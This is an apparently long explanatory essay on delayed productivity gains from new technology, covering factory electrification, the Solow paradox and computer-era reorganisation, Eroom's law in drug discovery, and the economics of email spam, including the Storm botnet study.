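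The gains came late mainly because factories already had serviceable buildings, engines and shafts. Scrapping them early would have cost more than electricity could save, so the unit drive spread mostly through new plants. Firms that did install motors often added them to the old equipment and had to maintain both. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* suggests that owners may also have struggled to plan the changes in recruitment, training and pay that had to accompany the new machinery.

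Other businesses had to change as well. Toolmakers still designed machines for belts and pulleys, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their product lines for individual motors. The power supply was another constraint. In 1909 manufacturers generated their own electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity, which was expensive for small firms. Steam turbines and larger regional networks then made purchased power much cheaper, and by 1919 utilities supplied 57 percent of motor capacity.

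Knowledge also spread slowly. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and provide free engineering work, because conversion did not automatically raise output. Engineers disagreed for decades about the best arrangement, and as late as 1926 a General Electric specialist recommended group drive for many uses.

Nobody collected statistics on which type of drive each factory used, so Devine dated the spread of the unit drive from engineering debates, machine design and the growth of utilities. The evidence linking the unit drive to productivity is firmer. David found that the rise in productivity during the 1920s was strongly associated with the spread of secondary motors, which drove individual tools and machines.

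### Wages, schooling and evidence from other countries

David later revised the account. He and Gavin Wright examined whether a few exceptional industries had caused the surge, and found that productivity grew faster in the 1920s than in the decade before in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries. Such a broad improvement suggests a common cause, and output per unit of capital rose most in the industries that electrified most.

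But David and Wright concluded that electricity alone could not explain the size of the change. More than a million European immigrants a year had arrived in the decade before 1914. War and then new laws ended that flow, and by the early 1920s industrial workers' hourly wages, relative to general prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher than ten years earlier. Employers responded by hiring more selectively and trying to keep good workers. This suited the new factories, where a mistake could disrupt a fast-moving line and workers with their own powered machines could use more judgement. High schools had also expanded just before the 1920s, so firms could find workers able to learn a succession of new routines.

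Manufacturing productivity growth also sped up in Britain and Japan as factories electrified. In Britain it rose from 0.6 percent a year before the First World War to 1.9 percent between 1924 and 1937. In Japan it rose from 2.2 percent between 1908 and 1920 to 4.3 percent in the 1920s, then fell back. Many Japanese workshops were too small for a steam engine and went straight from hand tools to small electric motors, so they had no line shafts to scrap.

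The most direct challenge comes from *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, in which Ristuccia and Solomou compared how much electricity manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan used per worker. They found no general rise in productivity as electricity spread. The American pattern did not hold reliably in the other countries, and across 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935 the correlation between electricity use and output per worker was moderate at best.

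They also dispute David and Wright's claim that Britain had caught up with American electrification by the end of the 1930s. British factories had by then electrified a similar share of their machinery, but for most of the interwar period American factories used about three times as much electricity per worker as European ones. Price is one likely reason, since British manufacturers in 1935 paid roughly 50 percent more per unit of electricity than American firms.

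These results count against the idea that a general-purpose technology raises productivity wherever it spreads. They are weaker evidence against the claim that reorganisation matters, because an industry could use a lot of electricity per worker in furnaces or old group-drive workshops without changing the layout of its factories. The British test also covers only five years, during a depression and recovery. The evidence from both sides is consistent with the view that cheap power was necessary for the American surge and that new buildings, better-trained workers and high wages determined its size.

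### The Solow paradox

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The contrast between fast-improving computers and slow productivity growth became known as the Solow paradox. Chad Syverson's *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017) gives these averages for growth in American output per hour.

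| Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.7% |
| 1974–1994 | 1.5% |
| 1995–2004 | 2.8% |
| 2005–2015 | 1.3% |

At 2.7 percent a year, output per hour doubles in 26 years. At 1.3 percent it takes 54 years.

David replied to Solow that an observer in 1900 could have said the same of dynamos, the generators that supplied electric power. He expected computers to raise productivity once firms had reorganised around them. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David 2000) measures the spread of computers by their share of the services that businesses obtain from their equipment. This share was an estimated 0.56 percent in 1979, 4.9 percent in 1985 and 13.8 percent in 1990. By this measure, the American economy of the late 1980s was about as far along in adopting computers as manufacturing had been in adopting electric power around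 1900.

The comparison is loose because the computer figures cover the whole economy and allow for improvements in quality, while the electrical figures count horsepower in manufacturing. A different measure could move the matching date by several years. The comparison still shows that Solow made his remark when computers were a small part of business equipment.

Steam power was also slow to raise productivity. Kishtainy reports Nicholas Crafts's finding that its effect on British productivity was noticeable only after 1830, more than half a century after James Watt improved the engine. The gains from computers came sooner and were larger.

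### What firms had to change to benefit from computers

The way computers developed made reorganisation harder. During the 1970s, several manufacturers sold machines designed for one task, such as word processing. Personal computers replaced them in the 1980s because one machine could run many programs and customers could upgrade it. But each firm then had to adapt a general-purpose machine to its own work. According to David, employees spent time learning programs that kept changing, and many companies used personal computers mainly as terminals for an old central computer. Like the Taftville mill, these offices added new equipment to an old way of working.

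The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt studied which firms gained more from computers. According to *The Innovation Tax* (2026), a study of American banks that reviews this research, firms gained more when they combined computers with decentralised decisions. For example, a computer that shows a clerk sales figures is more useful if the clerk can reorder stock without asking a manager.

Brynjolfsson and Hitt also examined timing in *Computing Productivity* (2003), using data on 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. When they compared changes over one year, computers contributed about as much to output as their cost would suggest. Over five to seven years, the contribution was up to five times as large. This is consistent with firms needing several years to change their procedures, with the benefits of those changes showing up as returns to computers. However, the study cannot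 fully rule out that firms with improving management both bought more computers and became more productive.

Company takeovers provide a better test. *Americans Do IT Better* (2012), by Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen, compared businesses in Europe owned by American multinationals with those owned by other multinationals. Both groups worked under the same local laws and in the same markets, but the American-owned businesses got more output from their computers. The difference was largest in the industries that had driven the acceleration in American productivity after 1995. When an American company took over a European establishment, the establishment's computers became more productive. Takeovers by other foreign companies had no comparable effect.

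The study attributes most of the American advantage to the way these companies managed people. They were more willing to promote and reward good performers and to remove poor ones, which made it easier to redesign jobs when the technology changed. The comparison was not an experiment, and American companies might have been better at picking establishments with room to improve. Still, it is hard to argue that the equipment alone determined the gain, because both groups could buy the same machines.

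### The productivity J-curve

The time and money that firms spend on reorganisation also distort productivity statistics. Accountants treat most spending on training and redesign as a running cost, although it creates capital that lasts for years. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson show that measured productivity is too low while firms build up this unmeasured capital, and that measured productivity growth is too high when they later use it.

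A hypothetical insurance office has 100 employees, each of whom settles one unit of claims a year. In years 2 and 3, ten employees stop settling claims to design new procedures and train their colleagues, which creates procedures worth 20 units. In year 4 all 100 return to claims and, thanks to the new procedures, settle 115 units. Interest and wear on the procedures total 5 units a year. Measured productivity is claims settled per employee. Full productivity also includes the procedures, as output while employees are developing them and as an input once they are in use.

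| | Counted output | Uncounted output | Uncounted input | Measured productivity | Full productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Years 2 and 3 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| Year 4 | 115 | 0 | 5 | 115 | 109.5 |

Measured productivity first falls by 10 percent, although the office still produces as much value as before. It then rises by 28 percent in one year, while full productivity rises by 9.5 percent. An observer in year 3 would conclude that the project had failed, and one who looked only at the change from year 3 to year 4 would greatly overestimate its success.

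The three economists estimate that US total factor productivity in 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than official figures showed, once they allowed for hidden investment connected with computer hardware and software. This difference in the level of productivity built up over decades, and it implies that by 2017 the later overstatement had not yet cancelled out the earlier understatement. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), which cites the estimate, uses the same curve to predict when companies will earn back their spending on AI.

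Brynjolfsson and his colleagues inferred hidden investment from share prices because it can't be observed directly. They reasoned that investors who value a firm at far more than its buildings and equipment must be paying for something else. Some of that premium could instead reflect market power or a stock-market boom. They seem right about the direction of the error, since firms do spend heavily on training and redesign, but its exact size depends on how much of a company's market value comes from such work.

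### Rival explanations for the paradox

Statisticians may have missed the productivity gains from computers. They calculate real output by dividing the value of sales by a price index, so an index that overstates inflation understates growth. The Boskin Commission, which reviewed the American consumer price index in the 1990s, concluded that it overstated the yearly rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points.

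David tested whether an error of that size could explain the slowdown. In the figures he used, TFP growth fell from about 1.4 percent a year in 1929–66 to 0.04 percent in 1966–89. Adding the full 1.1 points to the later period raises its growth to 1.14 percent, still below the earlier rate. This adjustment also assumes that the error began in 1966, which the commission gave no reason to believe. Much of the 1.1 points also came from a flaw specific to the consumer index.

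The economy's shift towards activities whose output is hard to count could have increased the error, but it accounts for less than 12 percent of the fall in labour productivity growth. These activities (construction, trade, finance and other services) grew from about 50 percent of private output in 1947–69 to 60 percent in 1969–90.

The rising number of new products is a better candidate. Statisticians often add a product to the price index only after its steepest fall in price. Assuming that shops stocked half of all new products, new items may have risen from 9 percent to 46 percent of the products in an average American supermarket between 1975 and 1992. Computers helped cause this increase by making it cheaper to design goods and track stock. However, the tenth new breakfast cereal probably adds less to a shopper's welfare than the first. Mismeasurement therefore explains part of the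 missing benefit, though probably a modest part.

Daniel Sichel proposed a simpler answer in 1997, that computers were too small a part of the economy to add much to growth. Between 1987 and 1993 computer hardware grew by about 17 percent a year and software by 15 percent, but hardware earned only about 0.9 percent of income and software 0.7 percent. Multiplying each growth rate by its income share, as in the calculation of TFP, gives a combined contribution of 0.17 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.7, or about 0.26 percentage points of growth a year.

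This calculation explains well why computers made little difference in the 1980s. It is also compatible with delay, since the share was small partly because adoption was still early. It assumes that computers earned an ordinary return, but the firm-level studies suggest that they eventually earned more, or at least that computers combined with reorganisation did.

The gains may also have been real but confined to a few industries. The economist Arnold Harberger distinguished productivity growth that is spread across the economy, like dough rising with yeast, from growth that appears in scattered places, like mushrooms. David and Wright found that growth in the 1920s followed the yeast pattern, whereas American data for the 1970s and 1980s looked more like mushrooms. In *Lessons from a Career in Productivity Research*, Baily (2023) likewise finds that a few industries, notably high-tech manufacturing,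 account for a large part of US productivity growth.

A 2001 McKinsey Global Institute study attributed nearly all of the acceleration after 1995 to six sectors. Two of them made computers and semiconductors, but the six also included wholesale and retail trade, which bought computers. Retailers used them to track stock and reorganise deliveries. Competition may be one reason they did so, since Baily's comparisons between countries found that productivity tends to be higher where competition is strong.

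The evidence suggests that computers had a weak effect on productivity before 1995 because they were still used on a small scale and firms were slow to reorganise around them. Mismeasurement made the effect look weaker still. These factors do not explain the other part of the Solow paradox, which is why growth in the rest of the economy slowed so sharply around 1973. Computers were such a small part of business equipment in the 1970s that neither their disappointing results nor the hidden cost of adapting to them could have been large enough to cause that slowdown.

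### Why the surge of the 1990s ended

When productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s, many economists saw it as the payoff David had predicted. In 2000, David thought a strong and lasting recovery was possible but warned that no market mechanism guaranteed it. After 2004, growth in output per hour fell by more than half. A theory of delayed benefits alone predicts the rise but does not explain the fall.

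Reorganising around a new technology raises a firm's level of productivity once. A retailer, for example, can replace paper stock records with a computer system only once. Suppose that each firm becomes 20 percent more productive when it reorganises around computers, and that firms do this one after another over ten years. Productivity growth is then about 1.8 percentage points higher during that decade, and returns to its old rate afterwards unless firms find further changes of similar value.

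John Fernald of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found evidence for this account in *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession* (2015). The slowdown began several years before the 2008 financial crisis, so neither the crisis nor the weak demand that followed can have started it. It occurred mainly in industries that made information technology or used it intensively, where productivity growth had earlier sped up. Fernald interpreted this as a return to normal growth after nearly a decade of exceptional gains. The fall in computers' share of business income after the 1990s also fits this account, because the weak-link model predicts it when other tasks limit output.

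According to Kishtainy, Robert Gordon argues that inventions such as electric lighting and running water changed daily life in ways that few later inventions can match, so fast growth has become harder to achieve. This could explain why growth after 2004 returned to a low rate rather than the rate of the 1950s and 1960s. Gordon's argument is harder to test than Fernald's claim because it depends on a judgement about future inventions.

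Mismeasurement does not seem to explain the end of the surge. Smartphones, search engines and online maps became popular after 2004, and many of them are free, so their value barely enters GDP. But Syverson calculated that American output in 2015 would have been about $3 trillion higher if productivity had kept growing at its earlier pace, and estimates of the value of free digital services fall far short of that. The slowdown also affected dozens of countries, and it was no larger in those that made or used more information technology.

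Hidden investment does not fully explain the slowdown either. Even if the whole 15.9 percent that Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate had built up after 2004, it would add only about 1.1 percentage points a year to growth up to 2017, less than the 1.5-point slowdown. Much of it must have built up earlier, since American firms had been investing in computers for decades.

The surge that came with electricity also weakened. TFP growth in American manufacturing fell from 5.3 percent a year in the 1920s to just under 2 percent between 1929 and 1937, though this was still much faster than before 1919. David and Wright see the 1920s as the start of a period of high growth that lasted into the 1970s. Electricity was not the only cause of that growth, because cars, aircraft and new chemicals spread during the same years. Ristuccia and Solomou point out that growth at any time reflects many technologies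 at different stages, which makes it difficult to attribute a boom or a slowdown to one of them.

Supporters of the delay theory could argue that the years after 2004 were a pause before computers bring more productivity gains. The evidence doesn't rule this out, but the argument is only useful as a forecast if they can identify the work that remains. An engineer in 1910 could have done this for electric motors by pointing to belt-driven lathes, multi-storey mills and the price of purchased power.

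## Drug discovery: faster laboratories and fewer drugs per dollar

Between 1950 and 2010, drug companies adopted DNA sequencing, automated screening, computer-aided design and other new laboratory technology on a large scale. Over the same period, the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending fell about a hundredfold. The technology made it much cheaper to produce and test possible drugs, but companies still struggled to predict which would help patients.

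### Eroom's law

Jack Scannell and three colleagues named this trend Eroom's law in a 2012 paper, *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*. "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards, a reference to Moore's law, which describes the steady doubling of transistors on a chip. They found that approvals per billion dollars had halved about every nine years since 1950. That is between six and seven halvings in sixty years, which gives the hundredfold fall.

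*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) repeats the 2012 paper's list of technical gains. During the 1980s and 1990s, new methods of synthesis increased the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s. Working out a protein's three-dimensional structure with X-rays came to take less than a thousandth of the labour it had needed 50 years earlier. The cost of testing a collection of compounds against a protein fell tenfold from the mid-1990s.

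The number of new drugs did not fall. Munos (2009) examined the roughly 1,200 drugs that the FDA had approved since 1950 and found that companies' output had been essentially constant. Eroom's law therefore mainly describes a rise in spending. Companies could afford the increase because their profits grew too, so patients and insurers ultimately paid much of the cost. Scannell writes in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, an essay for the OECD, that financial returns on research have fallen only since about 2000.

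Approvals are a crude measure of output, because a Covid vaccine that protects billions of people counts the same as a cancer drug that adds a few weeks of life. The healthy years that patients gain would be a better measure, but nobody can calculate them precisely, since doctors may take decades to learn how best to use a drug. Still, a hundredfold fall in approvals per dollar is too large to result only from how researchers count drugs.

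### Four proposed causes

The 2012 paper proposed four causes. The first is the "better than the Beatles" problem, in which a new drug has to compete with all the good old ones, as a new band would if every Beatles record were free. Generic versions, which other companies may sell once a patent expires, often cost about a tenth of the original price. They have grown from around a third of American prescriptions in 1994 to over 90 percent today. Nearly all antibiotics date from before 1970 and nearly all antidepressants from before the early 1990s, so a company with a new drug of either kind has to beat cheap medicines that already work.

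The second cause was the "cautious regulator". After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, the US Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendment of 1962, which required companies to prove that a drug works. Later drug scandals led to stricter requirements, which regulators rarely relaxed. The third cause was a tendency to "throw money at it". Research had been so profitable in the past that companies responded to problems with larger budgets and more staff. The fourth was the "basic research–brute force" bias, which led companies to overestimate how much molecular biology and mass screening would improve a drug's chances of success in humans.

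In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell told Lubroth that he still thinks these four explain the period up to 2010 reasonably well. He would rename the second, because regulators probably reflect what society expects of them. He has also developed the fourth into a mathematical argument.

### Why testing more candidates may add little

Scannell and Bosley model drug research as a series of decisions about which candidates to keep. A candidate might be a molecule or a biological target for a drug.

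1. A company starts with a large pool of candidates, few of which would work in patients.
2. Each candidate has a true clinical value, R, which the company cannot observe until late human trials. It also has a score, Y, on an earlier test, such as an experiment on cells or mice.
3. The correlation between Y and R, written ρ, is the test's predictive validity. At 1, the test ranks candidates exactly as patients' results would. At 0, it is no better than a lottery.
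4. The company keeps every candidate whose score reaches a threshold. Testing more candidates lets it set a higher threshold. To keep one in 100, it sets the threshold at 2.32 standard deviations above the average score, and to keep one in 1,000 it sets it at 3.09.
5. The decision is good if a large share of the candidates it keeps would work in patients. This share is the positive predictive value, or P(Y ≥ y and R ≥ r) ÷ P(Y ≥ y), where y is the test threshold and r is the clinical value a successful drug needs.

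If both measures follow a bell curve and are expressed in standard deviations from their averages, the relationship between them is

R = ρ × Y + √(1 − ρ²) × E

where E is everything about the candidate that the test misses. A high test score therefore raises a candidate's expected clinical value only in proportion to ρ.

Suppose one candidate in 100 would work, and that a candidate works if its clinical value is at least 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. A company keeps the top-scoring one of every 10,000 candidates it tests, and test scores have a correlation of 0.4 with clinical value. The kept candidates score an average of about 4.0 standard deviations above the mean, so their expected clinical value is 0.4 × 4.0 = 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. That is below the 2.33 required, and only about 21 percent of them would work.

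The company considers two improvements. If it starts with ten times as many candidates, the average score of those it keeps rises to about 4.5, their expected clinical value rises to 1.8, and 28 percent of them would work. If it instead raises the correlation to 0.5 with the original number of candidates, the expected clinical value of those it keeps is 0.5 × 4.0 = 2.0, and 35 percent of them would work. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

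| Candidates tested for each one kept | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 9% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 14% | 23% |
| 10,000 | 3% | 21% | 35% |
| 100,000 | 3% | 28% | 46% |

At a correlation of 0.1, testing a thousand times as many candidates barely helps. But if a company tests only 100 candidates for each one it keeps and the correlation is 0.4, testing ten times as many helps slightly more than raising the correlation to 0.5. Scannell and Bosley claim only that an increase of 0.1 in the correlation has the larger effect over much of the range they examined. Drug companies often screen very large collections, where improving the test helps more than testing more candidates.

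Adding more mediocre tests is a poor substitute for one good test. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, a tenth of all candidates would work, and each test is set so that a tenth of all candidates would pass it. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 with clinical value finds one good candidate for every 14 screened. Three tests in a row, each with a correlation of 0.6 with clinical value and with the other tests, find one for every 70.

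Few scientists would notice a difference of 0.1 in the correlation between a laboratory test's results and drugs' effects in patients. According to *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, a company would need results for hundreds of drugs to distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with confidence. Screening speed is easier to measure, because the company can count the compounds it screens every week.

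### Antibiotics, hepatitis C and cancer

The history of antibiotics fits the model well. Around 1930, researchers tested a few hundred compounds in infected animals. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, companies tested about 10 million compounds against single bacterial proteins and had less success. Unlike a test on an isolated protein, a test in a live animal can show whether a compound reaches the infection and whether the animal can tolerate it.

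A better test can help drug discovery, as it did for hepatitis C. Drugs that attack the virus directly were impractical to develop until researchers invented replicons, pieces of viral genetic material that copy themselves reliably in cultured cells. Companies could then use them to screen and improve compounds, which led to sofosbuvir, a very profitable treatment.

For decades, cancer researchers tested drugs mainly on fast-growing tumour cells, in dishes or in mice. Some blood cancers double in size every one to four days, while some colon cancers take ten weeks or more. The drugs that passed these tests often worked well against fast-growing cancers such as childhood leukaemia but did much less for most others. From about 2000, companies turned to drugs aimed at the products of particular cancer genes, but they kept many of the old tests. A cell line is genetically uniform, whereas most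 advanced tumours contain cells with different mutations, and some of those cells resist a given drug. As of 2018, about 5 percent of Americans with advanced cancer could expect to benefit from an approved drug of this kind.

Scannell and Bosley hypothesize from such cases that the average test in use across the industry gets worse over time, which can cancel out large gains in speed. In their account, good tests lead to good drugs, which eventually become cheap generics and remove the commercial reason to use those tests again, while poor tests stay in use because the diseases they represent remain uncured.

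The cases make this plausible, but nobody has measured the average correlation across the industry over 60 years. Scannell and Bosley criticise the common explanation that researchers picked the "low-hanging fruit" first, partly because its supporters use the growing difficulty of research as evidence that the easy discoveries are gone. Their own hypothesis would be circular too if the only evidence that a test is poor were that the drugs it selected failed. Researchers can get independent evidence by running drugs with known effects through a test and comparing the results with those effects. They have done this for some toxicity tests and cancer cell lines, but too rarely to establish an industry-wide trend.

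Failed trials can explain only part of the fall in approvals per dollar. About 90 percent of projects that reach human trials now fail. Even if none had failed in 1950, the lower success rate would account for only a tenfold fall. The remaining tenfold must come from higher spending on each candidate that enters trials. Poor tests may have added to that spending by making companies search for longer, but larger and more expensive trials are an obvious alternative explanation. Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, by a biotech investor, calls the rising cost of clinical development the primary driver of the trend.

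### What better absorption could fix

Part of the decline is a failure of absorption, because companies could have made better use of their new capability by spending more on better disease models (the cells, animals and simulations that stand in for patients). But the value of a good model is much harder for a company to keep than the value of a molecule, which it can patent. Once an early human trial shows that a new target works, competitors can make their own drugs against it without paying for the model that identified it. Because of this externality, companies invest too little in models. In March 2022, the ten largest contract research companies, which sell testing services to drug makers, were worth about 7.5 percent as much as the ten largest drug companies.

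Management practices made the problem worse. Scannell told Lubroth that scientists often know their models are weak but rarely admit it, because they fear managers will cut their programmes. The industry's standard financial models also treat success in one trial phase as statistically independent of success in the next, so a company that relies on them cannot calculate what a better early test would be worth. In a review of 28 documents that companies had prepared for first trials in humans, fewer than a third gave any reason for the choice of animal model.

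Regulation is a harder case. In the 1950s and 1960s, doctors could try new compounds on patients quickly and with few safeguards. Testing in humans was highly predictive, but it exposed patients to dangers that few people would accept today. Protecting patients is itself a better outcome, so its cost does not count as failed absorption, though the cost of unnecessary requirements does. American and European regulators allow first trials of cancer drugs with relatively little evidence that they work in animals, but some companies still pay for animal efficacy studies, perhaps because review boards and doctors expect them. Scannell and colleagues argue that the best policy is to spend as little as possible on a test that cannot improve a decision.

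Other parts of the decline would have happened even in a perfectly organised industry. Good generic drugs make it harder to improve on existing treatment, but patients still benefit from them. When a cheap pill already controls most people's blood pressure, people have less need for a new one, even if research on it looks unproductive. Some remaining diseases, such as advanced Alzheimer's, may also be hard to treat with any drug. Scannell distinguishes this difficulty from the general claim that ideas are getting harder to find, because researchers can easily propose treatments for these diseases but struggle to tell which would work.

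The two kinds of cause also interact. Successful drugs push companies towards diseases for which they have poor models, and weak incentives keep those models poor. Nobody has credibly estimated how much of the hundredfold fall each kind caused. Some of it is a consequence of earlier success, so slow institutions cannot explain all of it.

### The recovery since 2010

Approvals per dollar stopped falling around 2010. In his OECD essay, Scannell described a modest rise since then, but he more recently told Lubroth that the measure had stayed roughly flat. The FDA approved about 20 to 30 new drugs a year until around 2010 and has approved roughly twice as many a year since. If approvals per dollar stayed flat over that period, inflation-adjusted spending must also have roughly doubled.

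Genetics probably contributed to the improvement. When a single faulty gene causes a disease, researchers can identify the patients who have it and build a model that closely matches their illness. This raises predictive validity, so companies have moved towards rare diseases and genetically defined cancers. Some have also changed how they manage research, putting more weight on finding out whether a drug works than on moving it to the next stage.

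The move towards rare diseases also leaves fewer patients eligible for each new drug, so public health benefits may have recovered less than the number of approvals. Common diseases with many genetic causes have gained much less from these methods. Even so, the recovery supports the predictive-validity account better than a theory of general exhaustion, because it occurred largely in areas where researchers could build better models.

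### Artificial intelligence and the predictive test

In the model, AI can help a company by increasing the number of candidates, improving the test, or both. The first is easier. AI can propose molecules and predict their chemical properties, so a company can examine far more of them before making any. But judging by the table, examining more molecules will make little difference if the company's test has a correlation of 0.1 with results in patients.

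Drug researchers used earlier computational tools for much of the period when productivity fell. In his OECD essay, which draws on research up to 2022, Scannell expected AI to help mainly with chemistry and to have a modest near-term effect on the industry. Pattern-recognition systems need plenty of reliable data from problems like the ones they will be used to solve. For poorly treated diseases, much of the available data comes from the same weak disease models that failed to identify good drugs. AI systems have improved greatly since 2022, but better software alone does not show whether a mouse responds to a drug as a patient would.

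Scannell made a similar argument to Lubroth more recently, though with some optimism. He thinks some of the first companies to combine biology with computing repeated the industry's earlier mistake by choosing experiments because they were easy to automate. He compares many newer "AI-native" companies to factories that attached an electric motor to their old shafts and belts. He is more enthusiastic about companies that start from human data or realistic biology and then use AI to learn more from it. He advises some of the companies he praises and runs a drug company himself, so his examples are weaker evidence than his general argument.

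Testing more candidates helps much more when the test is good. At a correlation of 0.5, going from 100 to 100,000 candidates raises the share that would work from 13 to 46 percent, while at a correlation of 0.1 the same increase adds only one percentage point. If AI both improved the test and increased the number of candidates, the effect could be large. Century of Bio also expects AI to help produce more and better medicines, even though it attributes most of the decline in drugs per dollar to the cost of trials.

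Trial results can help show which kind of improvement AI has brought, but each phase tests something different. Phase I mainly tests safety and dosing in a small group of people. Phase II gives the first substantial evidence of whether a drug works in patients, and phase III tests this in a larger group. A high success rate in phase I could mean that AI designs molecules that the body handles well, but it would give little evidence of whether AI had chosen the right target for the disease.

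Even phase II success rates are hard to interpret. Scannell's recent work with John Mellnik separates the drugs in a trial into good and bad ones:

chance of passing = share of good drugs × chance that a good drug passes + share of bad drugs × chance that a bad drug passes

Suppose that 10 percent of the drugs entering phase II work, and that 80 percent of these pass the trial, as do 20 percent of the others. The pass rate is then 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26 percent. If AI doubled the share of working drugs to 20 percent, the pass rate would rise to only 32 percent. Researchers would need about 900 AI-designed drugs and 900 others to detect that difference reliably, so a few early successes or failures cannot show whether AI-designed drugs are more likely to work.

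The improvement would be clearer in phase III. About 31 percent of the drugs that passed phase II would work in the first case, compared with 50 percent in the second. If phase III passed 90 percent of the drugs that work and 10 percent of those that don't, its pass rate would rise from about 35 to 50 percent. The number of AI-designed drugs entering trials is known years earlier, but it mainly measures how fast laboratories produce candidates.

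## Email and spam

Email let anyone with a network connection write to thousands of people for almost nothing, but each recipient still had to read, sort or delete messages one at a time. Advertisers and criminals began to exploit this in the 1990s, and by the late 2000s most email was spam (unsolicited bulk messages). Unlike a drug company, which pays for its own failed trials, a spammer loses almost nothing when a message interests nobody, while millions of recipients may lose a few seconds each. Email remained usable mainly because providers built filters that remove most spam before anyone sees it.

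### Why email was easy to abuse

A company that advertises by post pays for paper, printing and stamps. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) cites rough costs of $250 to $1,000 per thousand letters and an average response rate of 2.15 percent. At the lower price, a million letters would cost $250,000 and bring 21,500 responses, or about $12 per response. If hardly anyone responds, the company loses money, so it has a reason to write only to people who may be interested. Email weakens that reason because sending it is almost free. Bruce Schneier's *The Economics of Spam* (2008) points out that one response in ten million is then acceptable.

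Email also made it easy for senders to hide. Mail servers exchange messages under rules called the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol, which date from 1982, when the network mainly linked universities, government agencies and research companies. The sending computer supplies the sender's address, and the original protocol gave the receiving computer no way to check it. Anyone could use a false address, just as anyone can write a false return address on an envelope. The protocol also let people write to strangers without asking first. Much of email's value came from that openness, so providers could not simply block all mail from strangers.

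Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist, argued in 1971 that information uses up its recipients' attention, so abundant information makes attention scarce. He added that the recipient then bears most of the burden of a message. If 10,000 people each spend five seconds deleting an advertisement, they lose almost 14 hours in total. This lost time is an externality, because the sender has no reason to take it into account.

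### From one advertisement to billions a day

In May 1978 Gary Thuerk, a marketing manager at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), sent an advertisement for new machines to about 400 users of the Arpanet, the research network that preceded the internet. Recipients complained, the network's administrators reprimanded the company, and few people sent similar advertisements afterwards. Social pressure was enough to deter them because the network was small and users knew who had written to them.

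Complaints were no longer enough to deter unwanted advertising by April 1994, when two American immigration lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, advertised their help with the US green-card lottery on more than 5,000 Usenet newsgroups. Usenet was a system of public discussion boards, separate from email but open to the same abuse. The lawyers ignored thousands of angry replies and later wrote a book about advertising online.

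Spam made up about 5 percent of email in 2001 and more than 70 percent in 2004. As it grew, providers began to block the internet addresses of computers that sent it. Spammers responded by sending through botnets, networks of computers that criminals control through malicious software, usually without the owners' knowledge. Filters looked for repeated phrases, so botnet software varied the wording of every message. Filtering also increased the volume of spam. If filters stop three messages in four, a spammer has to send four times as many to reach the same number of people.

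In December 2003, the US Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act, a law against deceptive commercial email. The following month Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, predicted at the World Economic Forum in Davos that spam would be solved within two years. He favoured methods that would charge senders money or require them to use computing time. Three years later, spam exceeded 90 percent of email in some regions.

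### How much a botnet earned

In early 2008, no one had reliably measured how many people bought anything advertised in spam. Kanich and colleagues did so by infiltrating Storm, a botnet that was already sending spam. A few master servers issued Storm's instructions, and intermediary computers relayed them to thousands of infected machines, which sent the mail. The researchers infected machines of their own in a controlled environment and ran eight of them as intermediaries.

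When instructions for a campaign passed through these eight machines, the researchers' software replaced the links in the messages with links to copies of the advertised websites. One copy imitated an online pharmacy that mainly sold drugs such as Viagra. Visitors could fill a shopping basket, but the site returned an error when they tried to check out, so it never collected their card details. The researchers counted each attempt to check out as a sale. Another copy imitated a site that offered an electronic postcard and asked visitors to run a program. The researchers replaced the criminals' program, which would have added the visitor's computer to the botnet, with a harmless one.

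The researchers argued that the study could only reduce harm, because Storm would have sent the same messages anyway and the copied sites were safer than the originals. The table covers the pharmacy campaign, which they observed for 26 days, and the first of two postcard campaigns.

| Stage | Pharmacy | Postcard |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347.6 million | 83.7 million |
| Messages that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million |
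| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 |
| Attempts to buy, or programs run | 28 | 316 |

The pharmacy campaign produced one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million messages sent, or one for every 3 million that mail servers accepted. Because there were only 28 attempts, the count could plausibly have been anywhere from 19 to 40 by chance, so the true rate could lie between one in 9 million and one in 19 million messages sent. Some of the 28 attempts may also have failed because the buyer changed their mind or the card was refused. The postcard campaign succeeded far more often, about once every 265,000 messages.

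The 28 shopping baskets were worth $2,731.88, nearly $100 each. Across 347.6 million messages, that is about $7.86 in revenue per million. A charge of one thousandth of a cent per message would come to $10 per million, more than the campaign's entire revenue. A spammer working on commission would have kept at most half the revenue, so half that charge would have made the campaign unprofitable.

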